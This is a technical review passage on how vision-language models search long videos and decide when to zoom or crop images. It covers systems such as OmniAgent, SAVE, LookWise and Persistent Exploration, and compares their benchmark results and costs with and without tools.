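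VideoBrain scored 41.3% on LVBench with an average of 21.6 frames, while its untrained base model scored 32.3% with 32 frames. On the long videos of Video-MME, it scored 49.8% with 19.1 frames, compared with 45.6% for the same base model. But 32 frames is very few for videos that can last two hours. In *ReViM*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the untrained model in one pass with a larger input, and it scored 48.5% on LVBench and 61.2% on the long Video-MME videos. So VideoBrain uses a small number of frames well, but giving the untrained model a larger input raised its scores more than the training did.

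OmniAgent, introduced in *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2026), starts with only the question and some facts about the file, such as its length and whether it has sound. It sees no frames until it requests them. In each turn, the model can request frames, sound, or a clip with both from an interval of the video, or it can answer. The base model is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes sound as well as images.

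In each turn, the model writes down what it noticed in the material it just received, reasons about what is missing, and makes its next request. The software then deletes the old frames and sound from the context and leaves only the notes. This deletion is nearly necessary because 60 frames at up to 768 tokens each can take about 46,000 of the 64,000 tokens available. It also keeps the amount of computation nearly independent of the video's length. On LVBench, the model averaged 8.5 turns and 53.7% accuracy on videos of 20 to 40 minutes, and 12.5 turns and 50.8% accuracy on those over two hours.

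Xing and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 58,000 rollouts written by Gemini 3 Pro. They kept only rollouts with a correct answer and coherent reasoning, including some in which Gemini had recovered from an invalid request. They then used reinforcement learning on questions that Gemini had failed to solve. Imitation raised the LVBench score from 43.0% to 48.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 50.5%. Ordinary training on questions and answers, without any searching, lowered the same base model's score from 43.0% to 41.6%.

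### One question, step by step

One of the team's examples uses a 44-minute film about traditional Japanese crafts. The question asks which statement about the Kyo-yuzen technique is not true according to the video. The options are that it has 10 stages, that the artworks contain very fine lines, that it includes steaming, and that artists paint on the cloth.

1. The model requests 60 frames from the whole film, one about every 45 seconds.
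2. It notes a segment on a dyeing craft with a similar name, Kyo-kanoko shibori, and requests the sound from 400 to 600 seconds. The narration confirms that this is a different craft.
3. It scans the following parts of the film with 50 or so frames at a time and finds segments on other subjects, including sushi, but nothing on Kyo-yuzen.
4. It reasons that the first scan may have been too sparse near the beginning and requests 50 frames from 50 to 150 seconds, two seconds apart.
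5. These show a museum segment, from 103 to 123 seconds, with the name Kyo-yuzen and a panel of numbered stages ending at 10. The model notes that the first option matches the video and suspects the last one, about painting on cloth.
6. It requests the sound from 100 to 140 seconds. The narrator describes more than 20 stages and a painter working directly on the cloth. The model answers that the first statement is the false one, which is correct.

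If the first scan began at zero, two of its frames fell at about 90 and 134 seconds, on either side of the museum segment. The model then looked elsewhere for several turns. If it had answered after step 5, it would have been wrong, even though its evidence was a real and relevant part of the video.

### A 7B agent against a 72B model

Xing and colleagues report that OmniAgent, with 7 billion parameters, scored 50.5% on LVBench, while the larger, passive Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 47.3%. OmniAgent used 203 frames on average, compared with 768 for the larger model. The two models differ in several ways besides active searching, so it may not account for all of the improvement.

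OmniAgent, unlike Qwen2.5-VL, can listen to the video, so some of its advantage may come from speech. The frame counts leave out the computation needed to process the audio. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model is also a weaker baseline than its size suggests, because the 7-billion-parameter version scored 45.3%, only 2 points less. OmniAgent's lead of 3.2 points amounts to about 50 of the 1,549 questions.

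OmniAgent's own base model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, is a more informative comparison. It scored 43.0% in one pass, so searching and the training for it added 7.5 points. On a sample of 100 questions with about 200 frames each, OmniAgent answered 51 correctly, its base model 41, and the 72B model 47. OmniAgent took 67 seconds per question, the base model 35, and the 72B model 75 on four times as many GPUs.

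Newer models score well above all of these results. Qwen3.6-27B scored 65.5% on LVBench in a single pass when Wang and colleagues tested it. OmniAgent is therefore weak evidence that searching makes up for a weaker model, though it is good evidence that a small model can learn to search a video.

### How much machinery a video agent needs

Wilk and colleagues ran six published video agents, including Deep Video Discovery, on the same two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 4. They used three test sets. Minerva has questions that take several steps of reasoning, on videos from two minutes to over an hour long. EgoSchema uses three-minute recordings from body-worn cameras, and VSI-Bench tests spatial judgment.

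With Gemini 3 Flash, none of the six agents outperformed the model alone on any of the three benchmarks. On Minerva, the model alone scored 64.8%, while the best agent, VideoLucy, scored 56.5% at nearly twice the cost. The team also built a deliberately simple agent that requests one frame at a time. It scored 52.8%, beating four of the six.

Their own system, SAVE, keeps that loop but lets the model request an interval instead of a frame. The software detects the scenes in the interval and returns the middle frame of each, up to 40 frames, with the words spoken around it. For intervals of up to 10 seconds, it returns the frames at higher resolution. SAVE scored 66.4% on Minerva and cost $32, compared with $80 for the model alone.

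SAVE argues for a simpler system, without the database of captions, the layers of memory or the teams of specialized agents. Searching more still helps. A version of SAVE limited to a single request scored 57.5%, almost 9 points below the full version, which can make up to 30.

Each comparison in the next table keeps the base model the same. Scores are percentages. MOV-Bench, in the fourth row, has questions that combine sound and image from several moments of a video.

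| System | Test set | Base model | Base model alone | With the system | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoBrain | LVBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.3 (32 frames) | 41.3 (22 frames) | Zou and colleagues |
| OmniAgent | LVBench | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 43.0 | 50.5 (203 frames) | Xing and colleagues |
| Active Video Perception | LVBench | Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5 | 68.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Active Video Perception | MOV-Bench | Qwen3-Omni | 52.8 | 35.3 | Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Active Omni-Modal Perception for Multi-Hop Audio-Visual Reasoning* |
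| Deep Video Discovery | Minerva | Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8 | 52.0 | Wilk and colleagues |
| Deep Video Discovery | Minerva | Gemma 4 | 51.6 (60 frames) | 52.5 | Wilk and colleagues |
| SAVE | Minerva | Gemini 3 Flash | 64.8 | 66.4 | Wilk and colleagues |
| SAVE | Minerva | Gemma 4 | 51.6 (60 frames) | 62.4 | Wilk and colleagues |

Searching helps much more when the base model would otherwise receive little of the video. SAVE added almost 11 points to Gemma 4, which received only 60 frames because of limited memory. It added 1.6 points to Gemini, which received a frame for every second, and that gain was within the range of chance. VideoBrain gained 9 points over a base model that received 32 frames.

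Published scores are not enough to judge a search method if the models differ. Deep Video Discovery scored 74.2% on LVBench with OpenAI's o3 in its own paper, far above most of the scores in the table, but when Wilk and colleagues tested it on Minerva, it scored 12.8 points lower than Gemini alone. Their test may understate how well the method works, because they used a small model to write the captions, allowed the agent only three rounds, and did not test on LVBench, where they expect a database to be more useful.

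They also tested whether input length matters by reducing Gemini's frame rate until it used about as many input tokens as SAVE, then comparing the two on Minerva. Accuracy is in percent.

| Length of video | Gemini in one pass | SAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| 5 to 15 minutes | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| 15 minutes or more | 54.9 | 63.7 |

Searching made no clear difference on short videos and added almost 9 points on the longest. Active Video Perception's result on MOV-Bench partly fits this pattern, because those videos average only four minutes.

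### Events between frames, and frames that only look right

Wilk and colleagues also built a test for events too brief for the sampling rate. Each of its 384 videos shows a square that cycles through four colors in a fixed order, and the model must pick the order from five options. The cycle repeats for the whole video, so the model does not have to find a particular segment, and only the spacing of the frames matters. One cycle takes 2 to 15 seconds, and the videos last 30 seconds to 10 minutes.

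When a cycle took up at most 1% of the video, Gemini answered 29% of the questions correctly in one pass, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. SAVE used about the same number of tokens but scored 65% by sampling a short interval densely. Over all the videos, most of which have longer cycles, Gemini scored 86% and SAVE 89%. Only 48 videos had such brief cycles, but a gap as large as the one in that group is unlikely to be chance.

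Agents can miss events in the same way. VideoBrain's text search draws on 256 candidate frames when the interval is long. Over an hour, those frames are 14 seconds apart, so a five-second event has about a 36% chance of appearing in one of them. If it doesn't, the search can't find it, whatever description the model writes.

A selector can also choose frames that fit the words of the question but show the wrong moment. In one example from Kaviani and AlRegib, a selector that ranked frames by similarity to the question chose none from the stretch that contained the answer, while a selector that spread its frames over time chose 25% of them from that stretch. If the question is why a player left the field, frames throughout the match fit the words about equally well, and the few seconds that explain the departure may fit them less well.

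FORGE tries to cover different parts of the question's meaning. It scales each frame's vector by the frame's relevance, then picks the set of vectors that spans the largest volume. An irrelevant frame has a short vector, and a near-duplicate points in a direction already covered, so neither adds much. In the example, 62% of FORGE's frames fell in the right stretch. With 64 frames on Video-MME, FORGE reached a recall of 0.415 for frames with the evidence, compared with 0.204 for an earlier method, but it still missed more than half of the marked evidence. Answers improved less, by at most 8.7 points over evenly spaced frames across eight open-weight models.

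### Order and duration

A few good frames may show what happened but not in what order or for how long. One Minerva question asks about the second set of results in a scrolling sports banner. Gemini, working from the whole video, chose the wrong game and answered 16 points. SAVE first found the banner by scanning the whole video, then went back to the beginning to check which result came first, and correctly answered 18.

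When Wilk and colleagues replaced single frames with intervals in their simple agent, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 62.7% on Minerva and from 70.0% to 77.0% on EgoSchema, the largest single improvement on both sets. Some of the gain probably comes from receiving more frames per request, not only from seeing them in sequence.

Zou and colleagues tested VideoBrain without each of its two tools, one that samples evenly spaced frames and one that searches for frames matching a text phrase. On LVBench's temporal questions, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 35.9% without the evenly spaced frames and to 31.1% without the text search. These questions apparently need both tools, the search to find the moment and the evenly spaced frames to show what came before and after. On questions that ask for a summary, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 43.4% without the text search, perhaps because frames chosen to match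 a phrase give a lopsided picture of the whole video.

There is less evidence about duration. In the closest tests, a model gives the start and end of an event and is scored on the overlap between its interval and the correct one, divided by the total time the two cover. On LongVALE, one such test, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 5.7% and OmniAgent 39.1%. OmniAgent was trained on LongVALE's training questions, which must account for some of the difference. Even a score of 39.1% leaves enough error to make an answer about how long something lasted unreliable.

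### Captions and notes

Systems such as Deep Video Discovery describe the whole video before any question arrives. This can be worthwhile when many people ask about the same recording, because the system describes it only once. It can also use a very large number of tokens. Wilk and colleagues stopped testing one such system, MR. Video, after it used more than 3 million tokens on the first video.

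The descriptions can also omit the detail that a later question needs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the notes record that an animal chased a rabbit but not the rabbit's color, so the agent has to return to the frames. Their system, ReViM, writes its notes as questions come in and adds to them. With Qwen3-VL-8B on LVBench, it scored 57.7%, compared with 55.4% and 56.5% for two systems that build their notes in advance. On long Video-MME videos, it used 57% and 44% fewer tokens than those two systems, respectively. The systems also differ in other ways, so the gap of one or two points is only rough evidence of how much writing captions in advance lowers accuracy.

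Captions do less harm as an index to the video than as a replacement for it. Xu and colleagues have an open-weight model describe every segment in advance, but their agent can go back to short clips for detail, and a separate step checks whether the evidence is sufficient. On videos longer than five minutes, the method raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on MOV-Bench from 45.5% to 60.9%.

The notes an agent writes while it searches can carry an early mistake forward. OmniAgent deletes the frames after each turn, and SAVE also keeps only text, which it condenses every five steps, so a wrong note stays wrong unless the model looks again. In another of OmniAgent's examples, the model had to find when the chair of a meeting strikes his gavel. It mistook a sound at about 700 seconds for the gavel and spent several turns around that point. It found no strike there, dropped the idea, and located the real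 one at 1,606 seconds, ten seconds before the video ended. This example is one of the successes the team selected.

Xu and colleagues blame this kind of accumulation for a result on MOV-Bench, where Qwen3-Omni scored 17.5 points lower with Active Video Perception than without it. They did not count the errors, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Their ablation gives it some support. On the longer videos, adding a planner to the model raised accuracy from 45.5% to 50.3%, and adding the checking step raised it to 60.9%.

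The same study varied which model did which job. Accuracy on the longer videos was 41.3% with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in every role. It rose to 48.7% when the stronger Qwen3-Omni did the planning and checking, and to 58.2% when Qwen3-Omni instead gave only the final answer. Xu and colleagues emphasize the quality of the search, but by these figures the model that interprets the evidence mattered more.

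## Deciding when another look is worth its cost

A model that can zoom or request more frames decides after its first look whether to look again, and after each further look whether to stop. A needless look takes time and can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but a model that stops too early answers without having found the target.

### Cropping only when the model is unsure

*LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a crop that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Asked what is prohibited when driving on the street in a photograph, the model correctly answered "speeding" from the whole picture. When it was also given a crop showing the signs "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!", it changed its answer to "slow down", which is what the sign tells drivers to do. In a second example, the model identified the powder on a drink as cocoa both with and without a crop, so the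 crop only added time.

The team wanted to predict such cases from the model's confidence, defined as the average probability of the words in its answer. They measured it before and after cropping on AOKVQA (questions that need everyday knowledge) and POPE (questions about whether an object is present). When cropping raised confidence, the confidence before cropping had mostly been low. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an answer that starts at 99% has almost no room to rise. The comparison also measures changes in confidence, not in correctness.

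LookWise needs no training and works as follows.

1. The model answers from the whole image. If its confidence reaches a threshold, that answer stands.
2. Otherwise, the model names the objects that the question is about. For "What kind of animal is on the red sign?", it names the red sign.
3. The software prompts the model with "where is the red sign" and records how much attention the words for the object give to each part of the image.
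4. It places a crop window on this map much as ViCrop does, with eight sizes to choose from instead of six. If the question names several objects, it draws one rectangle around all of them.
5. The model answers again from the whole image and the crop.

LookWise takes its attention map from the name of the object, whereas ViCrop takes it from the start of the answer. In one example, the question mentioned a steel ladder and a wagon. ViCrop's map covered the ladder but missed the wagon, while LookWise's covered both.

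With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LookWise raised accuracy from 75.9% to 86.4% on V\*Bench and from 58.9% to 70.0% on HR-Bench 8K. ZoomEye scored 89.0% and 68.4%, but took about four times as long as LookWise on HR-Bench 8K. Nearly all of LookWise's gain comes from where it crops. Cropping for every question scored 85.9% on V\*Bench, so using the confidence check to decide when to crop added one correct answer across 191 questions.

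The check is more useful for saving time on easy questions. With a threshold tuned on AOKVQA, the model cropped for only 32% of that benchmark's questions, total time fell from 26 minutes to 13, and accuracy rose by 1.1 points over always cropping. With a single threshold of 0.96 for every benchmark, LookWise skipped about 11% of the crops on average, and the accuracy gain on AOKVQA shrank to 0.3 points.

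On V\*Bench, the check skipped 23% of the crops, yet total time rose from 64 minutes to 78. A check saves time only if

cost of the first answer < share of questions skipped × cost of answering with a crop

Skipping 23% of a 64-minute job saves at most 14 minutes, and the extra first answers probably took longer than that. *When Do Fewer Visual Tokens Accelerate Multimodal Inference?* (2026) makes the same general point, that a router can take longer to run than the computation it avoids.

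### Training the decision

A model can also learn when to crop. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), the model must declare the tool on or off before it reasons. Its instructions are to choose "off" when the question concerns the whole scene or the object is already clear.

Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, give the model a shrunken image and let it either answer or request crops once. To create training examples, they had a model answer each question from both the shrunken and the full-size image. If the shrunken image was good enough, the example shows a direct answer. If not, another model located the evidence, and the example shows a request for the matching quadrant, half or center of the image. A model that had only imitated these examples requested too many crops, so the team added reinforcement learning with a cost:

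- a penalty for not cropping when the shrunken image was not good enough,
- a smaller charge for each use of the tool, which grows with the area requested,
- nothing for answering directly when that was enough.

The model, AwaRes, scored 80.3% across six benchmarks, using 36% of the visual tokens its base model needed to score 80.5% on full-size images. It was 5.7 times faster on average than zooming models that write long reasoning. Shabtay and colleagues attribute most of those models' delay to the reasoning text, so shrinking the images alone would barely speed them up.

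### Giving up too early

On hard searches, stopping too soon is the more common error. Sarch and colleagues had GPT-6.1 classify the failures of Qwen3-VL-8B on VisualProbe, where the model could use a zoom tool. In 75% of them, the model had given up or answered before it had enough evidence. A human annotator agreed with GPT-6.1 on 96% of a sample of 50.

Ordinary reinforcement learning did little about this. The team trained on 2,042 VisualProbe questions that a model without tools had failed in all 16 attempts. Accuracy on the hard level rose from 42.5% to 53.8% within 10 steps, then slipped to 50.0% by step 200. In the first 50 steps, 38% of rollout groups contained no right answer, so, as with GRPO, the model could learn nothing from accuracy in those groups. The reward also gave less credit to right answers that used extra crops, which may have encouraged the model to stop early.

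Their remedy, Persistent Exploration, changes what happens after a wrong answer in training.

1. The software deletes the answer and the reasoning just before it, but keeps the earlier crops in the context.
2. It inserts a fixed text saying that the evidence isn't decisive and that a different region needs inspecting, and it forces the model to request another crop.
3. This repeats until the model answers correctly or runs out of turns. Between 18% and 29% of failed attempts recovered, and the share of groups with no right answer fell from 38% to 23%.
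4. The model learns from the full rollout and also from each deleted answer, which usually counts against it. The inserted text is left out of the update. Including it lowered the final score from 70.3% to 63.7%.
5. The model also learns to judge whether each of its answers should be accepted or retried. In ordinary use nobody supplies the right answer, so this judgment decides whether the search continues.

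The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool.

| Training | VisualProbe, all | VisualProbe, hard | V\*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 42.5 | 89.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.7 | 50.0 | 92.7 |
| The same, forced to use every turn in the test | 62.3 | 52.8 | 92.7 |
| Fresh attempts at unsolved questions | 68.0 | 59.4 | 92.2 |
| Persistent Exploration | 70.3 | 66.0 | 93.2 |

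Making an ordinary model take more turns did not help, so a model has to learn how to use extra turns. The evidence that continuing a failed search beats starting over is weaker, because the 6.6-point lead on the hard level amounts to about seven questions. On V\*Bench, Persistent Exploration scored only half a point higher than ordinary reinforcement learning.

A model that keeps looking is also more likely to look again when it doesn't help. Premature stopping fell from 29% of rollouts to 10%, but the share in which the model revisited a region without learning anything rose from 5% to 63%, even though the reward penalized repeated crops. Most of the benefit came from the first few crops, since the trained model scored 65.2% with a limit of two crops and 70.3% with a limit of ten.

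Zooming improved the score of only one of the two commercial models in the study. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 38.1% on VisualProbe without tools and 66.0% with the team's zoom tool. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna scored 53.8% both with and without tools.

A search can also end without an answer. *ZoomLynx* (2026) lets the model abstain if it gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence, an absent target or an exhausted budget. The paper also checks whether the last crop in a rollout repeated an earlier one or added no evidence. The next section covers a related question, how often models keep cropping after they are already sure.

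### Moving the zoom into training

Wei, He and colleagues (2026) ask in *Zooming without Zooming* whether a model can learn to see small details without cropping. Their method, Region-to-Image Distillation, trains a small "student" model on the output of stronger "teacher" models.

1. Software finds the objects in a large collection of images and keeps regions that cover less than a tenth of the picture.
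2. It cuts out each region and doubles its size. Qwen3-VL-235B writes questions that the crop alone can answer.
3. Two strong models each answer four times from the crop. The question stays only if more than six of the eight answers agree.
4. The software returns to the whole image, draws a box around the region and adds the location to the question. Without the box, the question could be ambiguous. One crop shows three tennis balls, for instance, while the whole picture shows four.
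5. It drops questions that Qwen3-VL-8B already answers correctly in more than two of four tries, which leaves 74,000.
6. The student learns by reinforcement learning to answer from the whole image. In ordinary use it gets no box and makes no crops.

The teachers answer more reliably because they see only the crop. A student trained on questions and answers that a teacher wrote from whole images averaged 66.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 70.9% for the full method and 68.0% for the method without the drawn box.

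The same pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher and a final check by humans, produced ZoomBench, a test of 845 questions on counting, text, color, structure, material and identification. Each question comes with the whole image and a crop of the key region. The "zooming gap" is accuracy with the crop minus accuracy with the whole image. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Model | Whole image | Crop | Gap |
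|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9 | 63.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.2 | 70.1 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3 | 78.3 | 19.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.3 | 73.3 | 16.9 |
| ZwZ-8B (Qwen3-VL-8B after distillation) | 58.1 | 73.4 | 15.3 |

ZwZ-8B improved by 20 points on ZoomBench's whole images, but by only 5 to 7 points on V\*Bench and HR-Bench. ZoomBench probably favors it, because the model's training questions came from the same kind of pipeline as the benchmark's, though from different images. The gap between whole-image and crop accuracy also leaves out the questions that models miss even with the crop. Even Gemini 3 Flash missed 22% of the questions with the crop, and the tested models averaged only 56% on counting with it.

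ZwZ-8B averaged 81.9% in one pass across V\*Bench, the two HR-Bench sets and MME-RealWorld. Its base model averaged 76.5% in one pass and 79.1% with a zoom tool. Among models built on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the distilled version scored 75.9%, roughly matching the best zooming model of that size, Mini-o3, at 76.1%, while DeepEyes scored 74.4%. Wei and colleagues report that their models ran about ten times faster than the zooming ones.

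One explanation is that a web search adds new information, while a crop from an image encoded at full size only makes existing evidence easier to use, so a model can learn to do without the crop. This reasoning about crops does not extend to images that had to be shrunk to fit.

*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) supports the distinction. On V\*Bench, a finer first pass corrected most failures without any zoom. On ZoomBench, most failures remained even with an oracle crop, however fine the first pass was. Zooming would not help with those failures, which require better recognition.

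A model distilled to manage without crops may be a poor choice for images where it needs them. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) reports that released 4-billion-parameter models trained by distillation scored 2.3 to 7.4 points lower with a zoom tool than in a single pass, while using 1.4 to 2.5 times the GPU time. They still scored lower when the test forced them to zoom.

Work on the training data continues. *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) reports average gains of about 5 points across 25 benchmarks for three model sizes. *ZoomGain* (2026) builds its questions from differences between what is perceived in the whole image and in a zoomed-in view. In a comparison using 9,000 questions on matched images, its models beat those trained on the original method's data on all 14 benchmarks.

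### Looking again without new pixels

GazeVLM and ViThinker are in between. The model still chooses what to examine, but it encodes the image only once.

In Ebouky, Carrino and colleagues' *GazeVLM* (2026), the model writes a LOOK tag with the coordinates of a box, describes what is there and closes the tag. During training, software lowers the attention to everything outside the box by adding this number to the attention scores:

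β = −α × D² / (2σ²)

D is the distance from an image patch to the box, σ sets how quickly the bias grows with distance, and α sets its strength. Inside the box, D is 0, so the bias has no effect. After training, the software switches the bias off, and the model has to direct its attention without it.

GazeVLM's attention partly matches the box. The overlap between the most-attended patches and the patches in the box, divided by their combined area, was 0.13 for the untrained model, 0.36 for GazeVLM and 0.44 for GazeVLM with the bias back on. Blocking the LOOK tags lowered accuracy from 82% to 76% on 100 HR-Bench 4K questions and from 76% to 71% on 100 questions from the 8K set.

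GazeVLM scored 83.4% on HR-Bench 4K and 78.0% on 8K, about 4 points more than its base model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Ebouky and colleagues emphasize that it generated 266 tokens per question on the 4K set, compared with 1,325 for DeepEyes. But DeepEyes uses an older base model, and Qwen3-VL-4B also beat DeepEyes while generating only 114 tokens. Ebouky and colleagues acknowledge that GazeVLM fails when a target covers only a few pixels, because the encoder has already lost it.

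*ViThinker* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to generate visual features itself. The model can write a special token to request depth, object outlines, edges or patch features, and the next four positions hold its estimate of them. In the first stage of training, the model learns to match these estimates to the output of specialist vision models, which are not needed afterwards. The second stage adds a small penalty for each request, so the model learns to request only the features that help.

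ViThinker raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 74.5% to 81.4% on CV-Bench, which tests spatial relations and depth, using an average of 8.6 feature tokens. Generating all four kinds of feature every time took 16 tokens and scored 81.6%, while dropping some at random scored 74.9%. On HR-Bench 8K, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 72.5%. The features are estimated from the original image encoding, so they can make shape and depth easier to use but can't restore text lost in that encoding.

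### Tokens, seconds and accuracy

*AdaGround* (2026) gives the clearest figures on the resources another look uses. It tests Qwen3-VL-8B on locating items on computer screens, and the table shows the model's results on the OSWorld-G test.

| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | Visual tokens | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 64.7 | 1,700 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One fixed 4× crop | 70.7 | 5,300 | 2 | 3.1 |
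| Adaptive zooming | 72.7 | 10,400 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Adaptive zooming with all checks | 76.1 | 19,500 | 13 | 13.3 |

The first crop added 6 points and took about 2 seconds, while everything after it added 5.4 points and took about 10 seconds. Parallel calls would reduce the waiting but not the computation. FOVEA is a similar case, with more than six times the input of plain tool use.

A single crop can add little time if the model generates little text around it. *Q-Zoom* (2026), which crops only when the question needs it, kept 86% of the speed of ordinary answering and ran more than four times as fast as Thyme.

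No study has compared all these options on one model, so the choice depends mainly on whether the details survive the first pass.

- If the image fits within the model's token limit at full size, a single pass is usually the best choice, and a distilled model such as ZwZ-8B makes it more accurate. This covers many screenshots and ordinary photographs.
- If the image has to shrink and the question concerns one small detail, a low-resolution overview followed by one crop is the better choice. An 8K image at full size comes to about 42,000 tokens of 28 × 28 pixels, while an overview and a crop of 1,024 tokens each come to about 2,000. When most questions are easy, a confidence check or a trained decision avoids most of the crops.
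- If the image is large and crowded with lookalikes, as in VisualProbe, a persistent search is worth its repeated looks, with a limit on turns.
- If the difficulty is depth, layout or the relation between clearly visible objects, ViThinker is the better fit. GazeVLM suits questions about several moderately small objects that survive the first encoding.

Looking repeatedly usually costs more than a single pass, but a single pass over every second of a long video is so expensive that SAVE's repeated requests cost less than half as much.

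## Testing whether the crop changed the answer

Another look is useful only if it affects the answer, and a crop request in a model's output does not show that it did. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked what a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. The model writes and runs a few lines of code, then answers. The code only reloads the original image, and a model without tools also answers correctly.

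Three tests can show whether crops matter. The simplest compares the same model with and without the cropping tool. A stricter one lets the model crop but returns the wrong picture every time. The strictest swaps one crop and keeps everything before it the same. Wang, Peng and colleagues ran all three on open-weight models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026).

### With and without the tool

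In the simplest test, a trained model answers every question twice, once with the crop tool and once with instructions that leave it out. The difference in accuracy is the tool's effect. Wang and colleagues measured it for six models on five test sets. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V\*Bench with or without the tool, and on the other four sets the effect ranged from −1.4 to 0.0 points. Mini-o3 gained on all five sets, with the largest gain on VisualProbe, where its accuracy rose 21.3 points, from 33.7% to 55.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11.7 points on VisualProbe but lost 3.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Differences of two or three points on V\*Bench mean little, because Mini-o3's score there had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over four runs.

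The effect is a net figure. It combines the questions that the tool fixed with the ones it broke. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate them. They first sort the questions by whether the model answers correctly without the tool. They then check whether the model calls the tool when it is available, and whether the answer changes. This gives an exact identity:

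effect of the tool = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

The "schema" is the description of the tool in the model's instructions, which can change an answer even if the model never makes a call. Each term is a share of all questions and the product of three probabilities. For example:

call gain = P(wrong without the tool) × P(calls it, if wrong without it) × P(right, if wrong without it and calls it)

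The table applies the identity to 1,000 invented questions, before and after training. Without the tool, the model answers 600 of them correctly before training and 700 after.

| Without the tool | With the tool available | Term | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Calls it, now right | Call gain | 50 of 200 | 30 of 150 |
| Wrong | Makes no call, now right | Schema gain | 10 of 200 | 5 of 150 |
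| Right | Calls it, now wrong | Call harm | 30 of 300 | 8 of 350 |
| Right | Makes no call, now wrong | Schema harm | 6 of 300 | 3 of 350 |

Before training, the call gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 points. With the tool, the model gets 600 + 50 + 10 − 30 − 6 = 624 questions right, a gain of 2.4 points over its score without the tool. After training, it gets 700 + 30 + 5 − 8 − 3 = 724 right, again a gain of 2.4 points. The 10-point improvement with the tool, from 62.4% to 72.4%, came entirely from the model's own answers, though someone who saw only those two scores might credit better cropping. The tool both fixes and breaks fewer answers after training.

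### What training changed

The invented numbers roughly follow the pattern that Ma and colleagues found. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training in cropping, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did, on about 15,000 questions with the crop tool. The reward depended only on the final answer. They then tested 21 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights, including the one from before this training) with and without the tool on V\*Bench, both HR-Bench sets and the three levels of VisualProbe. The table gives averages over the six sets, in percent.

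| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Wrong answers that a call fixed | 9.7 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 |
| Right answers that a call broke | 39.8 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |

The last two rows count only questions on which the model called the tool. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL was less accurate with the tool than without it, and training closed most of that gap. Its accuracy rose by 23.4 points with the tool, but it also rose by 15.0 points without it. Qwen3-VL improved more without the tool than with it, so the tool's advantage shrank from about 8 points to 5. Ma and colleagues conclude that training reduces the harm from using the tool but does not teach the models to master it.

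By their measure, the tool accounts for 30% of the total change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL. The measure counts both increases and decreases, and the 22% for Qwen3-VL is mostly a decrease in the tool's advantage.

The rate of fixed answers could also be low because, as a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong without the tool are harder, so a call is less likely to fix them. The team checked this by following the questions that each model had failed at the start. The rate rose substantially on those questions, but barely rose on the ones that the model kept failing without the tool.

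The best evidence that the models improved by themselves is a control in which Ma and colleagues ran the same training without the tool. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after this training and 63.6% after training with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively.

Better cropping could still help. The team examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong with it. The model didn't use the tool on 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of those, it clearly should have on 82. In the 99 cases where it did use the tool, 52 had a wrong crop, 37 had a good crop but a wrong answer, and 10 had a good crop that was still too hard to read.

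Guo and colleagues did a similar count for Thyme and for DeepEyesV2, a successor of DeepEyes that writes code, on photographs, scanned text, charts and mathematics. When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, this corrected 9.3% of the answers and made 9.4% wrong, compared with the same model without tools. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable without them, compared with 96.0% for Thyme. These two shares somewhat favor the tool-free side, because a question counted as solvable without tools if either of two tool-free models got it right.

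Harder questions give a different result. *VisualNeedle*, a test by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), has 300 open-ended questions about crowded streets, shelves, documents and maps, and in 297 of them the target covers at most 1% of the image. With a crop tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 129 wrong answers but got 15 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the tool. The corresponding numbers were 75 and 20 for GPT-5.4, and 26 and 17 for the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B. So the tool's effect depends heavily on whether the questions need a closer look, and many questions in older tests don't.

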